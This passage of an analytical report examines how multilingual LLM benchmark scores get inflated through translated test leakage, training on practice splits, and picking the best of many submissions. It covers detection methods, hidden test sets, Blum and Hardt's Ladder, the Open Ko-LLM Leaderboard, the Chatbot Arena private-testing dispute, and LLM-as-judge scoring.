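| The test questions | A web page with a past exam and its answers | Memory of the answers |
| Translations of the test questions | A Spanish copy of an English test | Memory of the answers |
| The benchmark's official training questions | The practice portion of a Japanese reading test | Skill at this type of question |
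| Similar questions, bought or newly written | Thousands of invented licensing-exam questions | Skill at this type of question, and perhaps more |
| Ordinary material on the subject | Textbooks, laws and everyday Korean | Ability in the subject |

Researchers generally object to training on test questions or their translations, because the resulting score is a poor guide to performance on other questions. They disagree more about training on a benchmark's official training questions. Many older benchmarks included a training split for this purpose, alongside a test split for measuring the result, and using the training split is fair if every developer does so. On a leaderboard of general-purpose models, however, a model trained on one type of question may appear better at Japanese than its rivals only because of that training.

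Buying or writing questions similar to those on the test is harder still to judge. People call it "benchmaxxing" when the aim is a higher score on a particular test, but a model may learn something useful from the practice, as students do from past papers. One reasonable standard is whether the gain carries over to other tasks, but that is a matter of degree. A contest with prizes probably needs a rule that depends on a plain fact about the data, such as a ban on training on test questions, even though such a rule allows a lot of narrow practice.

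Developers can also tune a model to a test without training it on anything like the test's questions. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan's LLM-jp consortium chose the mix of training text for its newest models by trying 13 mixes in small training runs and comparing the results on llm-jp-eval, its own collection of Japanese tests. This is normal engineering, since developers need some way to choose a mix, but it means that llm-jp-eval slightly overstates how good the finished models are.

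### Leakage through a translation

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) provides the clearest early demonstration that training on leaked answers in one language can raise a model's scores in another. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 8B to translate three English tests into seven languages. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 7B on each translated test, making 36 passes through it, and tested the copies on the English originals.

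| Model and test | Before extra training | Trained on the English test | Trained on one translation (range over seven languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3–80.6% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2–79.9% |
| Llama, MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7–95.1% |
| Qwen, MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0–77.5% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6–84.0% |
| Qwen, MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0–90.4% |

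Every translation raised the scores on MMLU and MathQA. On ARC-Challenge, half of them lowered the scores, and Yao and colleagues suspect those translations were bad. French, Italian and Spanish versions of MMLU added 15 to 17 points, but Japanese and Korean ones added only 2 to 4.

Text-overlap checks miss this because they look for word sequences that appear in both the training data and the test, and a Spanish translation shares very few with the English original. Yao and colleagues also measured how closely each model could reproduce a question's answer options. Llama scored 10% before any extra training, 73% after training on English MMLU, and 2–5% after training on a translation of it, so the models trained on translations looked less contaminated than the original model.

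A national leaderboard usually faces the opposite risk, that a model trained on the English originals is then tested on the translations. The evidence for this risk is weaker. The Llama copy trained on English MMLU averaged only 52.0% across the language versions, the second-lowest average in the comparison. Memorised English answers apparently didn't carry over well to other languages, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model.

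Going over a test 36 times is also far more than is likely to happen by accident. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, instead mixed an Arabic translation of MMLU's test questions into English training data. All four of their small models improved on the English test, by between 2.8 points (a Qwen model) and 11.3 points (a Mistral model). Adding the Arabic questions also increased the total amount of training, which may explain some of the gain. Results were mixed on a reading test, where the passage contains the answer.

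Benchmarks of translation itself are more exposed to contamination, because a leak can include both the original sentence and its reference translation. For *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues added such pairs to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. This raised scores by up to 30 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches the reference.

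### LLM-jp and the jaster data

Training on official practice questions can raise a score more than many leaks do. LLM-jp built a dataset called jaster by turning the training splits of some of the tests in llm-jp-eval into 136,605 prompts and answers. *LLM-jp* (2024) compares two versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned in the same way on the same chat data, but with jaster added for one of them. The average score on llm-jp-eval, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.386 without jaster and 0.536 with it.

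Most of the gain came from a few types of question. Scores rose from 0.217 to 0.849 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.408 to 0.909 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The translation score fell from 0.780 to 0.714. The two models scored almost the same on six English benchmarks, at 0.380 and 0.383.

The consortium kept the training and test questions strictly apart, so none of this was leakage. Without jaster, the model's multiple-choice score was close to chance, and some of the gain may reflect knowledge it already had but couldn't express in the required format.

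On open-ended questions, the picture was very different. LLM-jp used a Japanese test of 80 questions on which GPT-4 judged how often a model's answer beat one from GPT-3.5:

| Model | Trained on jaster | llm-jp-eval | Win rate on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0-E | No | 0.386 | Not reported |
| v1.0-F | Yes | 0.536 | 6.9% |
| v1.1-I | No | 0.365 | 60.0% |
| v2.0-M | No | 0.387 | 65.9% |

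LLM-jp thinks that removing jaster was an important reason for the jump from 6.9% to 60.0%, because jaster's short, simple answers probably taught the model to reply the same way. But v1.1-I was also trained on additional English chat data and a set of Japanese instructions that people wrote from scratch. The two versions that differ only in jaster would have made a better comparison, but only one of them has an open-ended score.

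A leaderboard based on llm-jp-eval alone would have put v1.0-F above all of LLM-jp's later 2.0 models, even though they did far better on open-ended questions. The consortium stopped using jaster for those models because using it amounted to training for the individual tasks.

For its latest models, the team did use some evaluation datasets in later training, but only their training splits. It also put GSM8K, a set of English maths problems, in the main training text and gave it the highest sampling weight. Liu and colleagues disclose these choices, so readers can discount the affected scores. For most commercial models, readers have no way of knowing whether developers made similar choices.

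### How the detection methods work, and fail

If the training data is available, a program can search it for strings of words from the test. A match can be a false alarm, because an exam question may quote a law or a poem that appears in thousands of places without the question or its answer. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. LLM-jp has been developing a search by meaning, which could find similar documents in different languages, but this too requires access to the training data.

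**Question order.** People without access to the training data can check for contamination by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test file in its published order than in a shuffled one. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) explains that this method assumes the order of the questions carries no information, so a significantly higher probability for the published order suggests that the file was in the training data. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) used this method and found signs of contamination in almost all of the seven models it tested, on almost all of seven benchmarks.

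The assumption can fail when several questions share a passage, because the published order is then easier to predict even for a clean model. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the method caught only two of the six model copies trained directly on English tests and one of the 42 trained on translations. At the threshold they used, it would flag about two of 42 clean copies by chance.

**Changed answer options.** Shuffling the answer options can reveal contamination, because a model that has memorised "B" may keep choosing B. This test can wrongly flag an uncontaminated model that favours one letter, as Llama 2 7B favoured A. It can also miss models that were trained on the test questions. After Abbas and colleagues trained models on the Arabic questions and shuffled the options, the models picked the original letter about 25% of the time, as expected by chance.

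Yao and colleagues propose replacing a question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. A question about which gas plants absorb might then offer carbon dioxide, 1789, the Supreme Court and 14 metres. The new version is much easier for a model that understands the question, but a model that has memorised all four options as correct answers may choose the wrong one. On MMLU, this change raised the clean Llama's score from 63.8% to 90.1%, while the score of the copy trained on the Spanish translation fell from 80.6% to 62.8%.

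The method works less well when the options are numbers. Training a copy of Qwen on the leaked Japanese MathQA test nearly doubled its score, but the copy still gained 4.6 points from the easier options, barely less than the clean model's 5.7. The method can also cast suspicion on a model whose score isn't inflated. Microsoft's Phi-2 rose only from 23.8% to 25.0% on MMLU with the easier options, which Yao and colleagues read as possible contamination. But 23.8% is no better than guessing on four-option questions, and easier options won't help a model if it can't handle the test format.

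Abbas and colleagues suggest checking how often a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. They present this measure as a clue to what was in the training data, not as proof. A small Gemma model's consistency rose from 27% to 85% after training on the Arabic questions. However, it scored only 28% on the English test, so most of its consistent answers were probably wrong. A model that always answered A would also be perfectly consistent. Mistral's test score rose the most, but its consistency rose only from 24% to 31%.

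A model that does much better on a question's original wording than on paraphrases may have memorised the original. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models for this, using nine paraphrases of each question. It also tested whether the models could pick out the original question from reworded versions.

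| Benchmark | Model–language pairs flagged by rewording | Average recognition in the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (maths) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (maths, African languages) | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global-MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE (local knowledge) | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (Indian exams) | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Expected by chance | About 5% | 20% |

This is the best recent evidence on tests outside English, and it is fairly reassuring about the newer ones. Results on the older PAWS-X and MGSM deserve much more suspicion. But the two methods give different results for AfriMGSM. The rewording test also flagged only 1.2% of pairs on the translation benchmark FLORES, while earlier studies had flagged all seven models they tested on it.

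Both methods rely on another language model to write the paraphrases. If that model writes poor Amharic, its paraphrases may be harder to understand than the original, and a clean model will look contaminated. If it changes the wording too little, the test will miss contamination. Low contamination rates in smaller languages may therefore come partly from a weaker test. The quiz results also depend on the instructions, which name the benchmark. When Uppadhyay and colleagues showed models the same 100 maths problems under two different benchmark names, recognition changed by 1 to 23 points, depending on the model.

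**Fresh questions.** The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,000 old questions and 74% on 500 new ones. The standard error of the drop is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.023, or 2.3 points, so a drop of 6 points is unlikely to be chance. But the new questions may be harder, which would also lower the score. If similar models drop by 4 points, only 2 points are left unexplained, which could easily be chance.

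Testing a model on new questions also can't show whether it was trained on questions of the same type. The model trained on jaster did very well on the llm-jp-eval test questions, even though they were new to it.

### SILMA's secret check

SILMA, which runs a public Arabic leaderboard and makes its own Arabic models, calculates a contamination score for each entry. According to *ABBL*, SILMA keeps the method, the threshold and all scores below the threshold secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. It also limits each organisation to one submission a month. If a model shows evidence of contamination, SILMA removes it and investigates, and it can ban developers who abuse the system.

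Keeping the check secret makes it harder to evade, but it also means outsiders can't estimate how often it is wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are contaminated, and a check catches six of them but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It would then flag four or five clean models, so roughly four in ten of the flagged models would be clean. SILMA's check may be much more accurate than this, but the company hasn't published its error rates, which is awkward because it ranks its competitors.

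SILMA also published all the test questions, which it took from 64 existing datasets and partly reworded. A developer may have trained on one of those datasets long before the leaderboard existed. SILMA considers public tests unreliable because they are so easily contaminated, but it published this one because it thinks closed tests don't earn the same trust.

### BALSAM's hidden questions

BALSAM, a collaboration among academic and government institutions in the Middle East and beyond, chose a hidden test set instead. Developers can practise on 15,742 examples, but the 37,419 test examples stay private. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues say in *BALSAM* (2025) that only a small group responsible for quality and the platform has access to the test set. Most team members know only the raw material they contributed.

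This should make it much harder to train deliberately on the exact questions, but much of the underlying material is public. The team drew 68 of its datasets from xP3, a public collection built for training models, and translated another 483 from English. The 16 datasets it created from scratch contain 1,755 prompts, at most 5% of the test. A model may therefore have learned many of the hidden questions, or their English originals, from public data.

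The questions may also leak during testing. A developer can enter a model by giving BALSAM the address of a server that runs it. BALSAM then has to send its questions to that server, where the developer could save them, have people write the answers, and train the next version on them. A leaderboard's operator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but companies rarely hand over closed models.

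Developers have to trust that nobody with access passes questions to a favoured team, which is a lot to ask when governments in the region are building competing models. They also have to trust the quality of questions they can't see. Al-Matham and colleagues found formatting problems in about 17% of the datasets and duplicates in 7%, and report that they fixed them. Outsiders can't check whether any faults remain, or whether the scoring is fair. Scoring is a real concern because BALSAM's first method ranked the models completely differently from the method it later adopted.

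### Why answers don't reveal how a model was trained

Very different training data can produce the same answers. Suppose two models each score 85% on a Korean licensing exam and 85% on a fresh version of it. One developer trained its model on 50,000 purchased practice questions, and the other used textbooks and legal texts. Readers can't tell from the scores which model was trained on the practice questions. Asking both models to draft a legal opinion might show that one has a narrower ability, but that could have other causes, such as the model's size or how its developer taught it to format replies.

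Yao et al. and Abbas et al. could link a change in behaviour to contamination because they had trained the models themselves and had clean versions for comparison. Outsiders almost never have a clean version of a commercial model. A strange pattern of answers can justify questioning the developer, but it is weak grounds for accusing them of cheating.

Training data and records of how the developer used it are much better evidence, but few developers provide even a summary. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked at 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 87% included no contamination analysis. The three that did were all open-weight models, and none of their analyses covered leakage between languages. LLM-jp, by contrast, uses only training data that outsiders can obtain or reconstruct, so they can search it for the test questions, although finding translated copies in trillions of tokens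 would still be difficult.

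## Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer with clean training data can still get an inflated score by testing many versions of its model and publishing only the best result. Some versions happen to suit the test questions, so the highest score is partly due to luck. This practice, called submission selection, raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

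### What luck adds

Suppose several versions of a model would each get 60% of all possible questions right, and the developer tests them on the same 1,000 questions. By the standard error formula, each score typically misses the true 60% by about 1.55 points. Part of that error is common to all the versions, since they face the same questions, and only the rest can put one version ahead of another. If the versions' errors have a correlation of ρ, the best of N equal versions beats its true level on average by

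gain = SE × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten versions gains 1.55 × 0.71 × 1.54 ≈ 1.7 points, and the best of 27 gains about 2.2.

A correlation of 0.5 means that exactly one of two versions is right on 24% of the questions. Versions that share most of their training probably agree more often than that, which leaves less room for luck:

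| Equal versions tested | Average gain if two versions disagree on 24% of questions | Average gain if they disagree on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The first few versions add the most to the published score, and every gain would be smaller on a longer test. A gain of 1.7 points is about as large as the gap between second and third place on the African-language leaderboard. The gain disappears on new questions, where the winning version falls back to 60% on average.

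In practice, some versions are better than others. If true ability varies as much between versions as luck does, the highest-scoring of ten versions scores about 2.4 points above the average, and half of that gap is a real difference in ability. Testing ten versions is then a sensible way to find a good one, but the top version's score still overstates its ability.

### When each result guides the next version

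In the calculation above, the developer makes all the versions first and then compares them. Usually, though, a developer sees one score, changes the model and tries again. Small gains due to luck can then accumulate, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that, in contests where entrants submit lists of answers, an attacker can raise their score without knowing anything about the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

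On a test of 4,000 questions, the best of 400 random answer lists would score about 52% and the majority vote about 57%, but both would score 50% on new questions. With k entries and n questions, the error from voting grows with √(k/n), while the error from picking the best list grows much more slowly, with √(log k / n).

On language leaderboards, developers usually submit models instead of answers, so this exact attack is hard to carry out. But a developer who keeps only the training changes that raise the score is doing something similar without meaning to cheat.

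Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reduces what an entrant can learn from each result. The operator stores the entrant's best score so far. If a new version beats it by more than a set margin, the operator releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the operator shows the old score again. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 60, the operator shows 60 for a new version that scores 60.7 and 61 for one that scores 61.4.

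Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best question by question and requires a lead of one standard error. This requirement is lenient, since about 15% of equally good entries would meet it by luck.

Under ordinary scoring, a hundred times as many entries can make the worst possible error ten times as large. The same increase barely raises the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error, which grows with (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test examples.

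Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 entries from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Only a few entries in the top ten swapped places. The contest had little overfitting, so this test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable.

Even with the Ladder, an entrant can gain by submitting many equally good versions, because one may clear the margin by luck. An operator who runs the Ladder separately for each entrant also has to assume that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions an operator needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many questions.

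### The Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard

In September 2023, Upstage worked with the National Information Society Agency, a South Korean state body, to launch the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, which uses a hidden test. Developers submitted over 1,000 models in the first five months, according to Upstage's *Introducing the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024).

The leaderboard's first version used five tests, together called Ko-H5. Four were Korean translations of ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The fifth, Ko-CommonGen v2, was a new test of Korean common sense. GPT-4 drafted the translations, and 35 professionals reviewed three of the four for $80,000. The operators left HellaSwag unreviewed because checking it would have cost an estimated $720,000.

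The operators kept the Korean questions private and checked for leakage by looking for copies in three popular Korean training datasets. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* reports that the largest overlap was 0.92%, for Ko-MMLU. Even if a model that normally got 60% had memorised all the overlapping questions, its Ko-MMLU score would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points.

This is reassuring about direct copying, but the search covered only three datasets and could not detect training on the public English originals.

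*Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) followed the leaderboard for eleven months and analysed 1,769 models that completed the tests. It reports 2,230 submissions, although its monthly figures add up to 2,130. Monthly submissions peaked at 337 in November 2023 and fell to 33 in August 2024.

Most entries on the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard were adaptations of existing models. Models trained only on general text fell from 37% of entries at first to none by August 2024. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, usually made up 70–80% of entries and cost much less to make in many versions. The same model could appear several times because users chose which saved version to enter and at what numerical precision, according to the leaderboard's *FAQ*.

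**Scores.** Top scores rose quickly on some tests and stalled on others:

| Test | Questions | Weeks to reach 60 | Weeks to reach 70 | Weeks to reach 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko-ARC | 1,100 | 17 | 17 | Not reached |
| Ko-HellaSwag | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| Ko-MMLU | 14,000 | 26 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Ko-TruthfulQA | 800 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Ko-CommonGen v2 | 800 | 1 | Not reached | Not reached |

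The earlier five-month study gives somewhat different dates. In that study, Ko-HellaSwag scores reached 60 after six weeks. Ko-ARC scores were still below 60 in mid-February 2024, but Park and Kim report that they had reached 70 about three weeks earlier. The exact weeks are therefore unreliable, but in both studies the common-sense tests became easy much sooner than Ko-MMLU.

Picking the best of many versions can't explain most of this growth. On an 800-question test, the best of 1,769 equally good models that average 50% would score only about 6 points above that average, even if their errors were independent. The top score on Ko-TruthfulQA rose by about 30 points. Better base models from abroad explain part of the rise, and the five-month study found that score jumps usually coincided with advances elsewhere. Progress stalled after April 2024, which Park and Kim attribute to a lack of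 strong new Korean base models.

Training aimed at the tests probably explains another part. Upstage acknowledged in February 2024 that many models "are specifically tuned to perform well on the test sets", even though outsiders could not see the questions. Developers knew which English tests the operators had translated, so they could train on similar questions. They also got a separate score for each of the five tests, so they could see which training worked.

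A hidden test therefore mainly protects against memorised questions. Developers can still test many versions and publish the best, and they can use each published score to adapt their models. In this case, selecting the best version was by itself a small problem. The average of five tests with 26,700 questions in total has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would gain less than 1 point, though that could still decide first place between two close models.

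### The second version and its present state

The operators replaced all five tests in 2024. Kim and colleagues write that submissions had fallen because better scores no longer meant more useful models. They show that a reply from one of the first version's top models has awkward phrasing, stray symbols and a mix of languages.

All nine new tests are hidden. Five are professional translations of English tests, covering hard science questions, common sense, maths, emotional understanding and following instructions. The other four are native Korean tests of local knowledge, social values, harmlessness and helpfulness. Three of the new tests require the model to write an answer, which none of the old ones did.

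Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.48 for base models and 0.65 for adapted ones. The old tests correlated fairly well with the new multiple-choice tests (0.78) but poorly with the three written ones (0.36). A model could evidently do well on the old version without being good at writing answers.

Kim and colleagues hope that the low correlations mean the new tests are closer to real use. The correlations show only that the tests differ, and some of the difference is probably due to chance. The science test has 198 questions and the emotional test has 171. A model that gets 40% on the science test has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would gain nearly 4 points by chance. The effect on an equally weighted average of all nine tests would be well under 1 point.

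The leaderboard appears dormant. In a pinned notice, Chanjun's *Evaluation of Submitted Models*, the operators apologised for delays and promised more computing power. A user replied that no model had finished evaluation since November 14, 2024, and the thread shows no answer. Any rank that a developer still quotes from the leaderboard is relative to models of that time.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

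The best-known dispute about submission selection concerns Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), a site that ranks models by users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many anonymous versions there, see the results and publish only the one they liked. Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,800 comparisons from the site and identified anonymous models partly by asking them who had made them. The team counted 27 versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for images was included.

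To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where many of them worked. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulation suggested much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

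LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. It estimated that the best of 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and that this gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

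*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation mixes luck with picking a version that really is better. This criticism is largely right. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a developer would need scores that typically vary by about 65 points. The operators' estimate implies a typical chance error of only about 5 points, and the test with identical copies implies about 11, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between versions.

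Pointing to the overlapping intervals is a weaker reply, because the overlap supports Singh and colleagues' point that the 17-point gap could easily be luck. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving the model, and one who publishes the best of 27 gains about 21.

The value of a real gain on Arena is also debatable. LMArena regards helping developers find their best model as one purpose of a benchmark. But the version that wins the most votes may be better only at pleasing the site's visitors.

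Private testing also gives developers more Arena data to train on. Testing three private versions instead of one raised the share of prompts Cohere could collect from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes from real users.

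Both sides had something at stake. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own rules.

Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry on Arena was an experimental version customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was changing its own policies. More votes would not fix this problem, because a score for a model that the public can't use may be accurate and still mislead anyone who downloads the released version.

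### How Arena's rules changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at a time, but Arena did neither. The April 30, 2026 version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple versions before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

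The rules do restrict what happens after release. If a model collected votes anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply, LMArena had planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that offers early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Testing of a public model can't be stopped once it has begun.

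New votes remove the effect of luck only if the operator drops the old ones. Suppose a version gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and counts all 5,000 equally, about 6.6 points of the gain remain. Arena's rules don't specify whether it drops votes cast before release, but it is able to. In July 2026, it recalculated one Anthropic model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which gives no reason.

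### Submission limits and ways round them

Most operators that worry about repeated entries limit how often each entrant can submit. The Arabic leaderboard on Hugging Face allows five entries a week per organisation, and SILMA's allows one a month. Contests in other fields sometimes cap the total number of entries. LUNA25, a medical-imaging contest, allowed 15 in its development phase and at most two a week, according to a participant's question on its forum (jhjeon9's *Clarification on Submission Limits During the Open Development Phase*, 2025).

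The table shows how much luck each limit would allow on the 1,000-question test from earlier, if an entrant used every attempt in a year or phase on equally good versions that disagree on 24% of questions:

| Limit | Entries | Average gain of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Five a week | 260 | 3.1 points |
| Fifteen in total | 15 | 1.9 |
| One a month | 12 | 1.8 |
| Three versions, tested once | 3 | 0.9 |

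Cutting the number of entries from 260 to 12 removes less than half of the gain from luck. It limits adaptive overfitting more, because the worst possible error there grows with the square root of the number of entries and would fall by almost four fifths. A monthly limit also slows developers down, because they have to wait for each result before trying the next change.

All these limits depend on knowing who the entrant is. A company can enter models through a subsidiary, a university partner or a second account. If three partners in a national programme each make one entry a month and share the results, they get 36 attempts a year instead of 12. The extra attempts add only about half a point to their best score through luck, but they give the partners three times as much feedback. Partners often have good reasons to publish their own versions, so this need not be deliberate evasion.

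Merged models make the problem harder. A developer can merge two models by combining their parameters, for instance by averaging them. This requires no further training and can produce dozens of new versions in a day. Merging several high scorers also loosely resembles Blum and Hardt's majority vote, because it can combine their luck as well as their abilities. Anyone can merge open-weight models from different companies, so a limit on submissions per organisation doesn't restrict how many closely related models enter.

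The Korean operators asked developers not to submit merges without proper credit or significant changes. They identified only five among 772 entries, but they may have missed some because 270 entries had no documentation. Another 41 models had disappeared from Hugging Face after submission, so nobody could check what they were.

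## Human votes and model judges

If a user asks a language model for advice on opening a bank account, many replies could be good, so an answer key is of little use. Operators instead ask people or a model judge to assess the replies. The judge, human or model, either picks the better of two replies or marks each reply separately against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

### From votes to a ranking

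Arena and similar sites turn votes into a ranking with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If model A's rating is 100 points higher than model B's, A should win 64% of the votes between them. A program fits ratings to all the recorded votes, so it can also compare models that were never paired. If A wins 60% of votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, then A should win 69% against C under the formula.

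The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength, which is doubtful when voters use several languages. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of Hindi votes but only 40% of Tamil votes. They tie if each language gets the same number of votes, but A leads by 42 rating points if 80% of the votes are in Hindi. Visitors therefore determine how much each language counts in the ranking, usually without knowing it.

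Small gaps also take many votes to confirm. If 20 similar models are compared with each other equally often, each needs about 2,300 votes before a 20-point gap between two of them reaches 1.96 standard errors. Because each vote counts for two models, that makes about 23,000 votes in total. Separate rankings for ten languages would take ten times as many.

### AraGen

AraGen uses a rubric to rank models by their written Arabic answers. It comes from Inception, the company that develops Jais. The first version had 279 questions on general knowledge, reasoning, grammar and spelling, and safety, according to Hugging Face's *Rethinking LLM Evaluation with 3C3H* (2024).

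The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer that people have checked. It writes out its reasoning and then gives six marks, which the name 3C3H abbreviates:

| Criterion | Mark | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 or 1 | Does the answer agree with the reference? |
| Completeness | 0 or 1 | Does it cover every part of the question? |
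| Conciseness | 1–5 | Is it suitably short? |
| Helpfulness | 1–5 | Does it help the user? |
| Honesty | 1–5 | Is any extra information accurate? |
| Harmlessness | 1–5 | Is it free of offensive or biased content? |

The program rescales the last four marks to between 0 and 1, averages all six, and sets the score to zero if the answer is incorrect:

score = correctness × (1 + completeness + the four rescaled marks) / 6

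A correct and complete answer with marks of 3, 4, 5 and 5 gets (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.875. A wrong answer gets nothing, however clear and polite it is, so the judge's decision on correctness matters far more than its other decisions. If the judge wrongly rejects the answer in this example, the model loses all 0.875.

Inception planned to keep each set of questions private for three months, then publish it with the scoring code and switch to a new set. This lets outsiders check old results without giving developers the current questions. Developers can still train on the published sets, which resemble the next one because Inception tries to keep the format and mix of topics the same. Scores from different sets also aren't directly comparable, since the new questions may be harder.

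The replacements have also been slower than planned. Inception's *Redefining Arabic Ai Evaluation* (2025) dates the second set to March 2025, so the third was due that June. But in late 2025, the latest change in a file history from Inception's *Arabic-Leaderboards* was still an update to the second set's results. AraGen has since moved to a third set and gained a Hindi counterpart, HindiGen, according to Inception's *Multilingual Leaderboards*.

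Before launch, Inception tested five models as judges by comparing their marks with one person's. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at only 0.46, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 0.06. Some of the disagreement may come from the human marks, since only one person provided them.

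Inception chose Sonnet mainly because its marks changed least when it graded the same answers again. In three runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the Arabic model AceGPT 69, 55 and 49 points out of 100. Sonnet's three marks for AceGPT were within a point of each other, but it put AceGPT about a point ahead of Inception's own 30-billion-parameter Jais model in two runs and 2.6 points behind it in the third. AraGen's judge marks each answer only once, so models this close could swap places if it graded them again.

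### BALSAM's comparison of scoring methods

BALSAM, the Arabic suite with a hidden test set, first scored written answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. SILMA's 9-billion-parameter model came first, far ahead of much larger ones. Al-Matham and colleagues looked at the replies and found that SILMA's were simply short. If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" matches perfectly, while a correct 25-word reply scores badly. Arabic grammar makes this worse, because "book" and "the book" are each written as one word, and the two don't count as a match.

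The team then had three people each score 22 models' answers to 254 questions on a scale of 0 to 3, which produced 16,764 scores. It compared these with the scores from ROUGE and BLEU, which count matching words; BERTScore, which also gives credit for words of similar meaning; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge. Gemini first extracted the short answer from each reply, and the team also tried the other measures on these extracted answers.

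| Scoring method | Average correlation with human marks, full replies | Extracted answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| BLEU | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Gemini as judge | – | 0.92 |

Extracting the answers helped, but the older measures remained poor. The effect on the ranking was large:

| Model | Place by text overlap | Place by model judge | Place by human marks |
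|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 1 |
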